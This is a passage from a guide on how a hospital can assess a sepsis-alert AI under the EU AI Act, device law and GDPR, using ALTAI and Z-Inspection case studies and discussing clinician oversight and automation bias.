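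The position changes if the hospital adapts the chatbot. Suppose its IT department writes instructions that make the model screen ward notes for sepsis and shows the results on every nurse's screen. The hospital has given the software a medical purpose and takes on a manufacturer's role. If the adapted system counts as high-risk, the hospital also becomes its provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. The amended article obliges the original provider to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor's "not for medical use" clause keeps the vendor out of device law, and wording that also rules out high-risk uses can leave the hospital without the vendor's help, so the hospital should read the terms before it builds anything.

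### How much of the seven requirements is now law

The AI Act turns much of the Guidelines into binding duties for high-risk systems. The table lists the main articles. For medical devices, the articles on high-risk systems apply from August 2028.

| Requirement in the Guidelines | AI Act | What stays voluntary under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Articles 14 and 26 | Giving patients a choice about the software |
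| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, beside data protection law | Little |
| Transparency | Articles 12 and 13 | Telling patients about the alert, unless it is also an Annex III use |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Articles 10 and 16 | Involving patients and staff in the design; a fixed margin for equal accuracy |
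| Societal and environmental well-being | None; Article 95 encourages codes of conduct | Nearly all of it |
| Accountability | Articles 17, 72 and 73 | Independent audits beyond the notified body's |

On fairness, Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to look for bias in their data and deal with it, but it sets no limit on how far a system's sensitivity may differ between older and younger patients. If the hospital wants such a limit, it has to put one in the contract.

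Three recitals connect the Act with the Guidelines. Under Recital 7, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements as non-binding principles that should be translated into the design and use of AI where possible and serve as a basis for codes of conduct. Recital 165 encourages providers and deployers of all AI systems, whether high-risk or not, to apply further elements of the Guidelines voluntarily. Its examples include environmental sustainability and the participation of those affected.

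Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own, so a family could not sue the hospital for breaching recital 27. The recital still gives the hospital a good reason to apply the seven requirements to software the Act barely regulates, such as the drug-interaction check or a chatbot.

### What changed in July 2026

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules for medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to amend it. Parliament approved the deal in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council followed at the end of that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July.

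The rules for AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, and those for the uses in Annex III on 2 December 2027. According to the regulation, they were delayed because the technical standards and the national authorities that should supervise the system were not ready in time. Until the rules start, few of the Act's duties affect the sepsis alert. The Act's bans on certain practices already apply, and the hospital must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the amended Article 4 no longer requires any particular level.

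A product already on the market may stay outside the high-risk rules for much longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending articles, which apply the high-risk rules to a model first sold before August 2028 only once its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, the vendor may keep selling units of the same type. A hospital that installs the alert in 2029 could therefore receive software that never had to meet Articles 9 to 15, although the MDR would apply to it throughout.

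Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on national law, so a private hospital and a public one in the same town could face different rules for the same alert. People will also disagree about what counts as a significant change, and the constantly retrained triage software that Ferrario imagined would be hard to classify.

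The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Taylor Wessing welcomes this as a way to keep minor features out of the high-risk category. A patient monitor that uses AI to adjust its screen brightness might benefit from the change. The sepsis alert does not, because it is itself the medical device and Article 6(1) covers it as a product.

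To reduce duplication, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (detailed rules made under powers granted by a law) by 2 August 2027. These may limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law already gives equivalent or better protection, and only if overall protection does not fall. Parliament and the Council can object. Article 26, which sets out the hospital's duties as a deployer, is outside that range, so this relief is for vendors. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting the Act's risk and quality management into existing systems.

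The notified body that examines the alert under the MDR will check the AI requirements in the same procedure, so vendors will not need two separate assessments. The authorities must first have confirmed that such bodies are competent and independent. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment also lets vendors test AI medical devices in real-world conditions before sale, alone or with hospitals, subject to safeguards and to device law. This could help the invented hospital, which is too small to run its own trial.

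### Which standards exist

A vendor can prove compliance most easily by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a system conforms to one, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

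No harmonised standard yet specifies how accurate a sepsis alert has to be, how its vendor should examine training data for bias or how to design it for human oversight. A vendor may show the hospital a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The certificate has some value, but it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It also covers the company's processes, so it gives no assurance that the alert works.

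Standards are further along on the device side. Manufacturers have long used ISO 13485 for quality management, ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for the life cycle of medical software, so the hospital can already ask for evidence on all three. The amendment also instructs the Commission to request joint standards covering the AI Act and product laws such as the MDR, but vendors cannot use those until they are written.

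### Should one law be enough?

In the 2026 negotiations, Parliament tried to move the MDR from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the EU writes corresponding requirements into the sector's own law. The attempt failed for medical devices but succeeded for machinery. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement from the device industry's association, attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany.

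The association argues that the MDR already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance. In its view, a second set of obligations adds complexity and paperwork without raising standards, and could delay patients' access to new technology. It wants the AI requirements to apply to manufacturers only through device law, with one assessment.

This argument is strong where the laws overlap. Both require risk management, a quality system, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, and a small company does not make its sepsis alert safer by documenting the same risk twice in different formats.

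But some of the AI Act's duties have no full equivalent in the MDR. The MDR's rules on training data are not as specific as the Act's, and it does not require a system to keep automatic logs. It also does not give the hospital duties comparable to those of a deployer, such as assigning competent people to oversee the software. The 2026 regulation justifies the Act as a complement that deals with risks particular to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, which are among the most likely problems with a sepsis alert.

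TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, also wants to keep devices under the AI Act. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned in September that the MDR reform could take medical devices out of the Act almost unnoticed. It later said that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Testing organisations earn money from those checks and manufacturers save money without them, so both sides have a financial interest.

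Which law contains the requirements matters less than whether a transfer from the AI Act to device law preserves them. Machinery law offers a reasonable model. The Commission must add requirements to it that reflect those in the AI Act, and these should apply by August 2028. If device law took over the rules on data, logging and oversight in the same way, patients would lose little. A transfer that left those rules for later would not be worth making.

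### The revision that could change the answers

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR (COM(2025) 1023). *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), cites an official evaluation that found that the current rules create unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. The Commission says that excessive requirements can lead manufacturers to withdraw products or delay their launch, which also harms patients.

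The proposal would rewrite Rule 11 so that the class depends more on how serious the patient's situation is, which would put more software in the lower classes. Software that dropped into class I would usually no longer need assessment by a notified body, and so would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1). A tool that suggests exercises for mild back pain might drop into class I. The sepsis alert should stay in a higher class, because sepsis can kill within hours.

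Trevino explains in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the proposal would also end fixed five-year recertification. MedTech Europe (2026) supports open-ended certificates and simpler procedures for changes to a device, and says they maintain patient safety. Software can become less accurate as patients and laboratory methods change, and without a scheduled review, checking for this would depend more on the manufacturer's monitoring and the hospital's own figures.

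Its effect on the AI Act would be larger. The proposal would make device law the main framework and apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, an idea that failed in the 2026 negotiations. Moving medical devices to Section B would remove the vendor's direct duties under Articles 9 to 15 and, unlike the delegated acts, the hospital's duties under Article 26. If the revision becomes law before August 2028, the high-risk rules might never apply directly to a sepsis alert.

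In early December 2026 the revision was still a proposal, and Parliament and the Council had to agree on a text before the law could change. Parliament's health committee had approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December. The Council adopted its position on 8 December. The same day, the testing association TÜV-Verband welcomed progress on the reform in *Medizinprodukte* but warned of lower safety requirements for AI. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) had suggested in July that talks between Parliament and the Council could start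 around the end of the year.

The hospital should ask the vendor now for the alert's MDR class, its certificate and the date the first unit went on sale, and should not buy the alert without a valid certificate. The contract should commit the vendor to meeting the duties in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act by August 2028, whichever law ends up containing them, and to reporting every design change before it reaches the wards.

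## Organising the assessment: self-assessment lists and outside panels

A valid certificate allows the hospital to buy the sepsis alert, but the hospital still has to judge the alert against the seven requirements and decide whether patients will benefit. Its own staff can work through a list of questions such as ALTAI, which the expert group wrote, or outside experts can examine the system, as in the Z-Inspection method. Developers and researchers have tried both approaches on medical software.

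### Preparing the assessment

The hospital should begin by writing down what the alert is for. Otherwise, members of the team may assess different uses. For example, nurses on adult general wards receive an alert when a patient's risk of sepsis passes a set level, then repeat the vital signs and call a doctor if they are abnormal. Nobody uses the score in intensive care. Nobody uses it to rule out sepsis either, because at the 33% sensitivity assumed earlier, two out of three patients with sepsis get no alert.

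In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends a team that includes designers and developers, data scientists, procurement staff, the front-line staff who will use the system, lawyers and managers. Its examples do not include patients, although it encourages organisations to involve everyone with a stake. The hospital should add a former sepsis patient or a relative, and at least one nurse who works nights. The developers work for the vendor, so they should answer questions but not vote on the conclusions.

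The expert group asks teams to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start the questionnaire. This assessment examines how the system could affect rights under the EU Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights. Its sample questions cover discrimination, children's rights, data protection, and freedom of expression and assembly. A sepsis alert for adults has little effect on free expression or children's rights. The samples omit the Charter's right to health care, which is the right most at stake if the alert regularly misses one group of patients. The rights assessment comes first because most of ALTAI's questions concern safeguards, and the team can't judge a safeguard until it knows whom the system might harm. Article 27 of the AI Act also requires an assessment of effects on rights, but that duty concerns uses listed in Annex III, so it would apply to this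 alert only if the software also ranked emergency patients.

The team should also agree on what counts as evidence before it sees the vendor's answers. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use a scheme in which every claim needs evidence and an argument that connects the two. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) proposes adapting this scheme to AI. Suppose the vendor claims that the alert finds patients whom staff have not yet recognised. A brochure would not be evidence of that, but the hospital could test the claim by running the software for three months without showing anyone the alerts, then comparing the time of each hidden alert with the time treatment began. In that period the hospital would see about 350 patients with sepsis, enough to measure a sensitivity of 33% to within about five percentage points.

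### What ALTAI contains

ALTAI has one section for each of the seven requirements, divided into 19 subsections. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* (Amram, Cignoni and colleagues, 2022) counts 63 questions, many with follow-ups. Most questions begin with "Did you" or "Could the AI system" and call for a yes or no answer. If the answer reveals a risk, the follow-up questions concern what the organisation has done about it. A few questions offer other options. Under human oversight, for example, the team marks whether a person can intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide when to use it.

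More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The High-Level Expert Group on AI also held 50 in-depth interviews with companies. Participants wanted a list that was easier to use and fitted better with existing rules. The revised list has fewer questions, less overlap, fewer adjectives open to interpretation, and a clear distinction between legal duties and recommendations, according to the group's website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Amram and colleagues still found terms they could not apply without outside advice, such as an "adequate" working definition of fairness.

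Organisations may pick the ALTAI questions that fit their system and add their own. This flexibility makes ALTAI usable in a hospital, but two completed lists may answer different questions. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements, and it disclaims liability for the results. A vendor therefore cannot offer a completed list as proof that its system meets them.

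Many questions in the self-assessment list are for developers, such as whether they simulated attacks on the system. A hospital buying finished software can't answer these, so it should send them to the vendor and attach the replies to the contract. The hospital should answer the questions about staff, patients and local procedures itself.

### Three questions, answered badly and well

The table paraphrases three ALTAI questions and gives invented answers for the sepsis alert.

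| Question | Weak answer | Good answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do procedures exist to stop users relying on the system too much? | Yes. The alert is only advice, and the doctor always decides. | Nurses do the routine sepsis check every four hours, alert or no alert. The sepsis nurse reviews all missed cases monthly. If patients without an alert wait longer for antibiotics than before the software arrived, the medical director suspends it. |
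| Does a tested fallback plan exist? | Yes. The vendor guarantees 99% availability. | If the software fails, a banner appears on ward screens and nurses use a paper score. The IT department tested this on two nights in March. Eleven of twelve wards switched to paper, and the twelfth has since had training. |
| Did the team consult affected people about the definition of fairness? | Yes. The vendor tested for bias and found none. | The team met the patients' council and a group for older people. Both preferred equal sensitivity to equal numbers of alerts. The hospital accepts a gap of at most five percentage points between patients over and under 75. |

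All three weak answers could be true. But a tired doctor may still follow an alert that is only advice, or take the absence of an alert as reassurance. A guarantee of 99% availability still allows more than three days of downtime a year, and nobody has tested what nurses would do during that time. The answer on fairness addresses a different question, since a vendor can test for bias without consulting anyone.

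The good answers contain claims that an outsider could check and might find false. The fallback answer even records a failure. An assessment in which every answer is an unqualified yes should make the hospital suspicious, because real tests usually find a problem.

### ALTAI in Parkinson's disease and melanoma

The EU-funded AI-PROGNOSIS project develops models that use clinical records and data from everyday devices to estimate a person's risk of Parkinson's disease, how the disease will progress and how the patient will respond to medication. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (Saad, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project assigned ALTAI's requirements to six stages of work, from the first specification to external testing and management.

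They also asked ten of the project's developers and data scientists to rate the importance of each subsection from 1 to 3, and converted the averages to a ten-point scale. Accuracy, privacy and fallback plans were in the top group, which scored between 7.1 and 8.4. General safety and traceability scored only between 5.0 and 5.8. Effects on work and on society scored 4.8 and 4.7, which is lower than it looks, because the lowest possible rating becomes 3.3 on the ten-point scale. The respondents considered environmental effects irrelevant to the project. No patients or clinicians took part, and Saad and colleagues warn against generalising from ten people on one project. Still, the ratings are a good reason not to let developers choose which ALTAI questions to skip.

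According to Saad and colleagues, the ALTAI self-assessment list prompted early discussion of fallback mechanisms, accessible screens and the ethics of giving people a risk score. They do not compare the design before and after using the list, so it is hard to say how much the list changed it. Some of the most useful practices, such as numerical checks at each stage, came from the team's own experience rather than the list.

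The team could not resolve two of the project's problems with ALTAI. They wanted to check the models for bias, but data protection rules and ethics review prohibited or discouraged collecting data on race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Without those data, nobody can tell whether a model works worse for a minority. The team also found that simpler models, which are easier to explain, sometimes missed long-term patterns that complex ones captured. ALTAI has questions about both explanation and accuracy, but no rule for choosing between them.

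The melanoma project was at an earlier stage. Amram and colleagues, a group from law, biomedical engineering and computer science, applied ALTAI to a planned tool that examines a photograph of a skin lesion and recommends seeing a dermatologist if the lesion looks suspicious. The exercise produced some sensible proposals, such as sending uncertain cases to a clinician and using a short survey to identify vulnerable users who should not use the tool alone. However, most of the answers describe what the developers "shall" do, so they are plans rather than results.

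Some of the answers are also weak. Under human agency, the group sees no risk of over-reliance because the tool only does pre-screening, but under transparency it warns that non-expert users tend to follow the tool's results even when they are wrong, and that faulty AI can mislead experienced clinicians too. The group gives an accuracy formula based on the training data, although according to ALTAI's glossary a model needs testing on examples it has not seen. On fairness, the group answers that the tool is fair to people with the same characteristics as those in the dataset, who are mostly light-skinned because melanoma is more common among light-skinned people. This leaves out patients with darker skin, whose melanomas are rarer but just as dangerous to miss.

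An expert team completed ALTAI in good faith, but the team's published answers still contradicted each other. ALTAI has no step for checking the answers for consistency.

### Z-Inspection and Copenhagen's emergency calls

Z-Inspection adds outside reviewers. Its developers began work in late 2018 and first tried it on a device that predicts heart disease. Their best-documented health care case concerns the 112 emergency line in Copenhagen, where dispatchers failed to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Every minute without resuscitation cuts the chance of survival by roughly 10%. A start-up built software for the city's emergency medical service that transcribes calls and alerts the dispatcher when the words suggest a cardiac arrest.

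The method has three phases. In the set-up phase, the organisers look for conflicts of interest, choose experts from several disciplines and decide what the assessment will cover. About 30 people took part in the Copenhagen case, including philosophers, doctors, lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists. They excluded the vendor to avoid a conflict of interest and did not sign a confidentiality agreement, so they could not inspect the model. But the service that had commissioned the software took part, and two of its staff co-wrote the published assessment.

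In the assess phase, the panel worked through scenarios of an emergency call from the viewpoints of the caller, the dispatcher, the paramedics and the patient's family. Members then described possible problems in their own words. Four working groups separately matched these problems to the expert group's four principles and seven requirements, and the results were merged in a workshop. The method limits discussion in this way because, according to Zicari and colleagues, their experts had no trouble finding issues and would otherwise have gone on talking indefinitely.

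The last task in this phase is to verify the claims made about the system. The resolve phase then produces recommendations and, where necessary, a plan for monitoring the system over time. When Zicari and colleagues published their findings in July 2021, they had not yet verified the claims, and the software had been in live use since the previous autumn.

### The randomised trial

The panel had unusually good evidence because the emergency service had run a randomised trial, which Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) report in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. From September 2018 to December 2019, the software analysed calls as they came in. When it suspected a cardiac arrest, whether the dispatcher saw the alert was decided at random. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls and then removed 4,588, mainly false alarms, which left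 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%), and those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, and the two groups started giving resuscitation instructions about equally often.

Across all the calls it processed, the software on its own recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. If dispatchers in the alert group had acted on every alert, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed and identified the others about 20 seconds sooner. But fewer than one in five alerts concerned a real cardiac arrest.

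The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but a gain that large turned out to be impossible because dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests. The counts are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly seven points. The trial also did not measure survival. The service told the panel that a survival trial would need several centres or about eight years, similar to the nine years the invented hospital would need for sepsis.

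ALTAI's fallback question also applies, because the software processed only about 75% of the calls during the study. The servers were too small and kept failing.

### What the panel found and recommended

The panel listed ten issues. Dispatchers did not know whether the alert was advice or an instruction and could not see why it had appeared. The software missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a strong dialect, because the company had trained it on Danish calls from 2014. Patients and callers had not consented to the study, and the regional ethics committee had waived approval for it. The software had no CE marking as a medical device, and the panel advised the service to ask the authorities whether it needed one.

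One issue was that the software had not significantly helped dispatchers to recognise cardiac arrests. The panel filed this under societal and environmental well-being, in the subsection on society and democracy. The placement is odd because this is the most important fact about the emergency service's software, but none of the seven requirements fits it better.

Besides checking the software's legal status, Zicari and colleagues recommended that the service should:

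- show dispatchers which words triggered an alert
- retrain the model on calls that better represent the population, or warn dispatchers when a call is unlike the training data
- involve patients and callers in redesigning the system
- study how the dispatcher's questions affect the software's accuracy

The case for showing the words is weaker than the panel suggests, because the trial showed only that recognition did not improve, not why. Dispatchers may have distrusted the software, as the panel concludes, but they may also have overlooked the alert or grown tired of false ones. The panel itself considered all three explanations. Interviewing dispatchers before redesigning the screen would have been an inexpensive way to find out.

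### Reasoning about conflicts between requirements

The panel also identified nine conflicts between values and sorted them into three types, using a scheme from a 2019 report by Jess Whittlestone and colleagues for the Nuffield Foundation. A true dilemma would arise for any AI system built for the same problem, a dilemma in practice comes from the features of one particular system, and a false dilemma can be resolved with a known technical solution. The panel classified eight of the nine as true dilemmas, including the conflicts between privacy and accuracy and between accuracy and explainability.

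At least one of those labels looks wrong. The panel called the conflict between fairness and accuracy a true dilemma because the software is accurate on average but may work badly for minorities. But the panel also recommended retraining on more representative calls, which could make the software both fairer and more accurate. That would make the conflict a dilemma in practice, caused by the choice of training data. The label matters because people who believe a conflict is unavoidable are likely to stop trying to resolve it.

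The conflict between autonomy and accuracy, over whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert, is harder to resolve. Zicari and colleagues point out that a patient in cardiac arrest is equally badly off whether the software misses the arrest or the dispatcher wrongly dismisses an alert. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and the service would have sent about 1,500 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest. That would have increased such journeys by only 2.7%, which seems reasonable for a condition that kills within minutes. But it would be reasonable only as long as enough ambulances were free for everyone else, and dispatchers would have to send help on alerts they believed to be false.

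A hospital can reason about its sepsis alert threshold in the same way. Suppose a lower threshold would raise sensitivity from 33% to 50% and reduce specificity from 82% to 65%. The software would then flag 238 more patients with sepsis a year and give about 3,100 more false alerts. If doctors are already treating about two-thirds of the flagged patients, as in the earlier example, roughly 83 of the 238 would be new to them. At ten minutes each, the extra false alerts would take 520 hours of nursing time, or a little over six hours for each patient newly found.

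The team should then look for a way to avoid the conflict, such as a second blood test that might filter out many false alerts before they reach a nurse. If no such fix exists, the team should ask who bears the burden. Here it falls on the nurses and on the ward's other patients, who get less of the nurses' attention. The team should also set limits that no gain can override, such as the agreed margin between older and younger patients. Starting sepsis treatment earlier is probably worth six hours of nursing, but a ward that is already short of staff might reasonably disagree. Either way, the team should record its reasons, as the Guidelines recommend.

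### A diabetes tool assessed during design

The Copenhagen panel examined software already in use. Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, used Z-Inspection at a much earlier stage of development, on a Seoul National University prototype for polygenic risk scores for type 2 diabetes. These scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's inherited risk of the disease. The prototype shows which genes contributed most to a score, so that doctors can explain it to patients.

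Separate groups examined the medicine, the technology, and the ethics, law and human rights. The medical group found that the developers had not specified who would use the tool, at what point in a patient's care and for which decisions. It noted that nobody had tested whether the charts helped doctors to explain the score. The developers had trained the model on Korean and Japanese data, and the technical group wanted a warning whenever a patient fell outside that population. It also wanted the tool to notify doctors and developers if accuracy dropped below a medically acceptable level, and wanted its use suspended until accuracy recovered. The technical group judged the tool not ready for clinical use.

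These findings resemble the ones from Copenhagen, but they came while the system was still a prototype, when the developers could easily act on them, for example by defining its purpose. In Copenhagen, dispatchers had already started using the alert while the panel was still asking whether it was advice or an instruction.

The project also handled the conflict between accuracy and privacy well. More genetic data might make the score more accurate, but it would expose more of the patient's most sensitive information. The medical group proposed calculating the score's accuracy with different amounts of genetic data to see whether using more improves it substantially. If it doesn't, the developers can use less data without losing much accuracy.

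Panels can also fill in boxes on a form for the sake of it, and other conflicts in the project's tables seem to have arisen this way. One sets human oversight against transparency, but the explanation beside it is that doctors need to see how uncertain a score is, which serves both requirements.

The project combined Z-Inspection with HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, which rates possible harms by their scale, scope, probability and reversibility. The group used ChatGPT to draft a list of human rights concerns. The draft needed substantial correction, and it was difficult to discuss because no one in the group could explain its contents or felt responsible for them. A hospital that used a chatbot to fill in its ALTAI answers would probably have the same problem.

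### Choosing between a list and a panel

| | ALTAI, completed by the hospital | Z-Inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | A small team and a series of meetings | About 30 experts in Copenhagen, with workshops and working groups |
| Independence | Low, since the hospital assesses its own plans | Higher, but the system's owner helps with the assessment |
| Repeatability | Same questions each time, but answers depend on the team | Same steps each time, but issues depend on who is on the panel |
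| Power to stop a project | None | None; the panel can only recommend |

If six hospital staff spent four half-days on ALTAI, they would use about 100 hours, while 30 experts would need nearly 500 hours for the same meetings. Few hospitals could organise the larger assessment for every piece of software, and a drug-interaction check does not need it.

An outside panel's independence is worth paying for when the hospital has a stake in the answer, but such panels have limits. In Seoul, the project's leader worked at the same graduate school as the tool's developers. In Copenhagen, the panel had no access to the model, although it obtained anonymised trial data and reproduced the published results. A notified body must also approve the sepsis alert, so an outside organisation will already have examined it. A local panel should therefore concentrate on what the notified body does not see, such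 as night staffing and how the hospital's patients differ from those in the vendor's tests.

Neither method has been shown to give consistent results. The four Copenhagen groups worked separately, so the assessment could have measured how often they agreed, but the published version does not report this. Hospitals could easily test consistency by giving two teams the same vendor documents and comparing their conclusions.

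Critics object that self-assessment is only box-ticking. An organisation that has already decided to buy the software has an incentive to answer yes, and ALTAI does not require it to prove its answers. The melanoma answers support this objection. Amram and colleagues themselves note that the European Parliament called in 2020 for impartial external assessment against defined criteria. Saad and colleagues consider static checklists unsuited to keeping a system trustworthy over time.

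The objection holds for ALTAI as a certificate, but it is less persuasive about ALTAI as a way to find gaps. A team that has to write down its fallback plan may discover that it has none, which is useful even if no outsider reads the answer. The remedy for empty answers is to require evidence for each one and have someone who did not write them check a sample. Two or three outsiders, such as a sepsis specialist and a statistician from another hospital, could do this in a day or two. The hospital could save a full panel for systems that are new, hard to inspect or likely to cause serious harm.

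Neither method includes the power to stop a project, so the hospital has to create it. Zicari and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make an organisation follow their recommendations, and none of their five recommendations was to suspend the software, even though the trial had found no significant benefit. Before the assessment begins, the hospital should name one person, such as the medical director, whose signature is required to switch the alert on. It should also list the findings that would rule out signing, including a failed fallback test or a sensitivity gap above the agreed margin. These limits will be much harder to set once the hospital has paid for the software and trained the staff.

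## Checking that clinicians can oversee and overrule the system

The medical director can refuse to switch the sepsis alert on, but once it is running, nurses and doctors have to notice when it is wrong. The Guidelines call this human oversight, and the AI Act will require it for high-risk systems. Both rely on clinicians usually recognising a wrong output when they see one. Experiments give good reason to doubt that they do, so the hospital should test whether its own staff do on the wards.

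### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The High-Level Expert Group on AI distinguishes three forms of oversight, and the sepsis alert needs all of them. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides whether and when to use it.

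The nurse who repeats the vital signs after an alert and the doctor who decides on antibiotics are in the loop only for the 3,850 patients a year whom the software flags. The software also classifies the other 16,150 patients, 938 of whom have sepsis, but no clinician reviews those results. Staff could not review them all, and the Guidelines accept that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. The safeguard for these patients is the nurses' routine sepsis check every four hours, which must continue after the software is introduced.

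The sepsis nurse who reviews missed cases each month is on the loop. She might notice that alerts doubled on every ward after the laboratory replaced an analyser, which a nurse at a single bedside could not see. The medical director is in command and can keep the alert out of intensive care or suspend it.

### What the AI Act asks of the vendor and the hospital

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The vendor can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

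- understand what it can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it in a safe state

For the sepsis alert, a safe stop should trigger the same ward-screen banner and paper score as a breakdown.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the hospital's own duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the alert is dangerous even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives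 before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A hospital that plans to log how quickly each nurse responds should assume this duty applies.

Automation bias is the weak point of clinician oversight. The AI Act requires the vendor to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, which is a much weaker requirement than preventing it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That context includes conditions the vendor can't control, such as a short-staffed night shift.

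Inspectors will also find oversight hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover it. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment to find out whether a nurse would press it.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrow, and when such a decision uses health data, it needs safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involvement is only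 a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU extended the rule to some scores. A lender had refused a loan to a person with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the lender's step counted, the applicant would lose protection, because the lender often cannot explain the score and the agency would not have to.

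A sepsis score that doctors nearly always follow may also count as a decision. The court's reasoning supports this view, since a doctor who always agrees with the software protects the patient no better than the lender protected the applicant. But doctors also act on nearly every dangerously high potassium result, and nobody regards the laboratory analyser as the decision-maker. The doctor decides what the result means for this patient and can examine the patient before treating. A high rate of agreement is therefore not enough to show that the score is the decision. A better test is whether the doctor considered anything besides the score.

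Under the planned procedure, the sepsis alert should fall outside Article 22, because a nurse repeats the vital signs and a doctor decides. The decision could still become automated in two ways. Doctors might begin to order antibiotics on every alert without examining the patient. Or managers might drop the four-hourly check for patients with low scores to save time, so that the software alone determined who got a sepsis examination. The second change carries a legal risk because the data protection authorities give access to health services as an example of a significant effect. It is unclear how far the SCHUFA ruling applies to hospitals. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so the hospital's data protection officer should check the current text.

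### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

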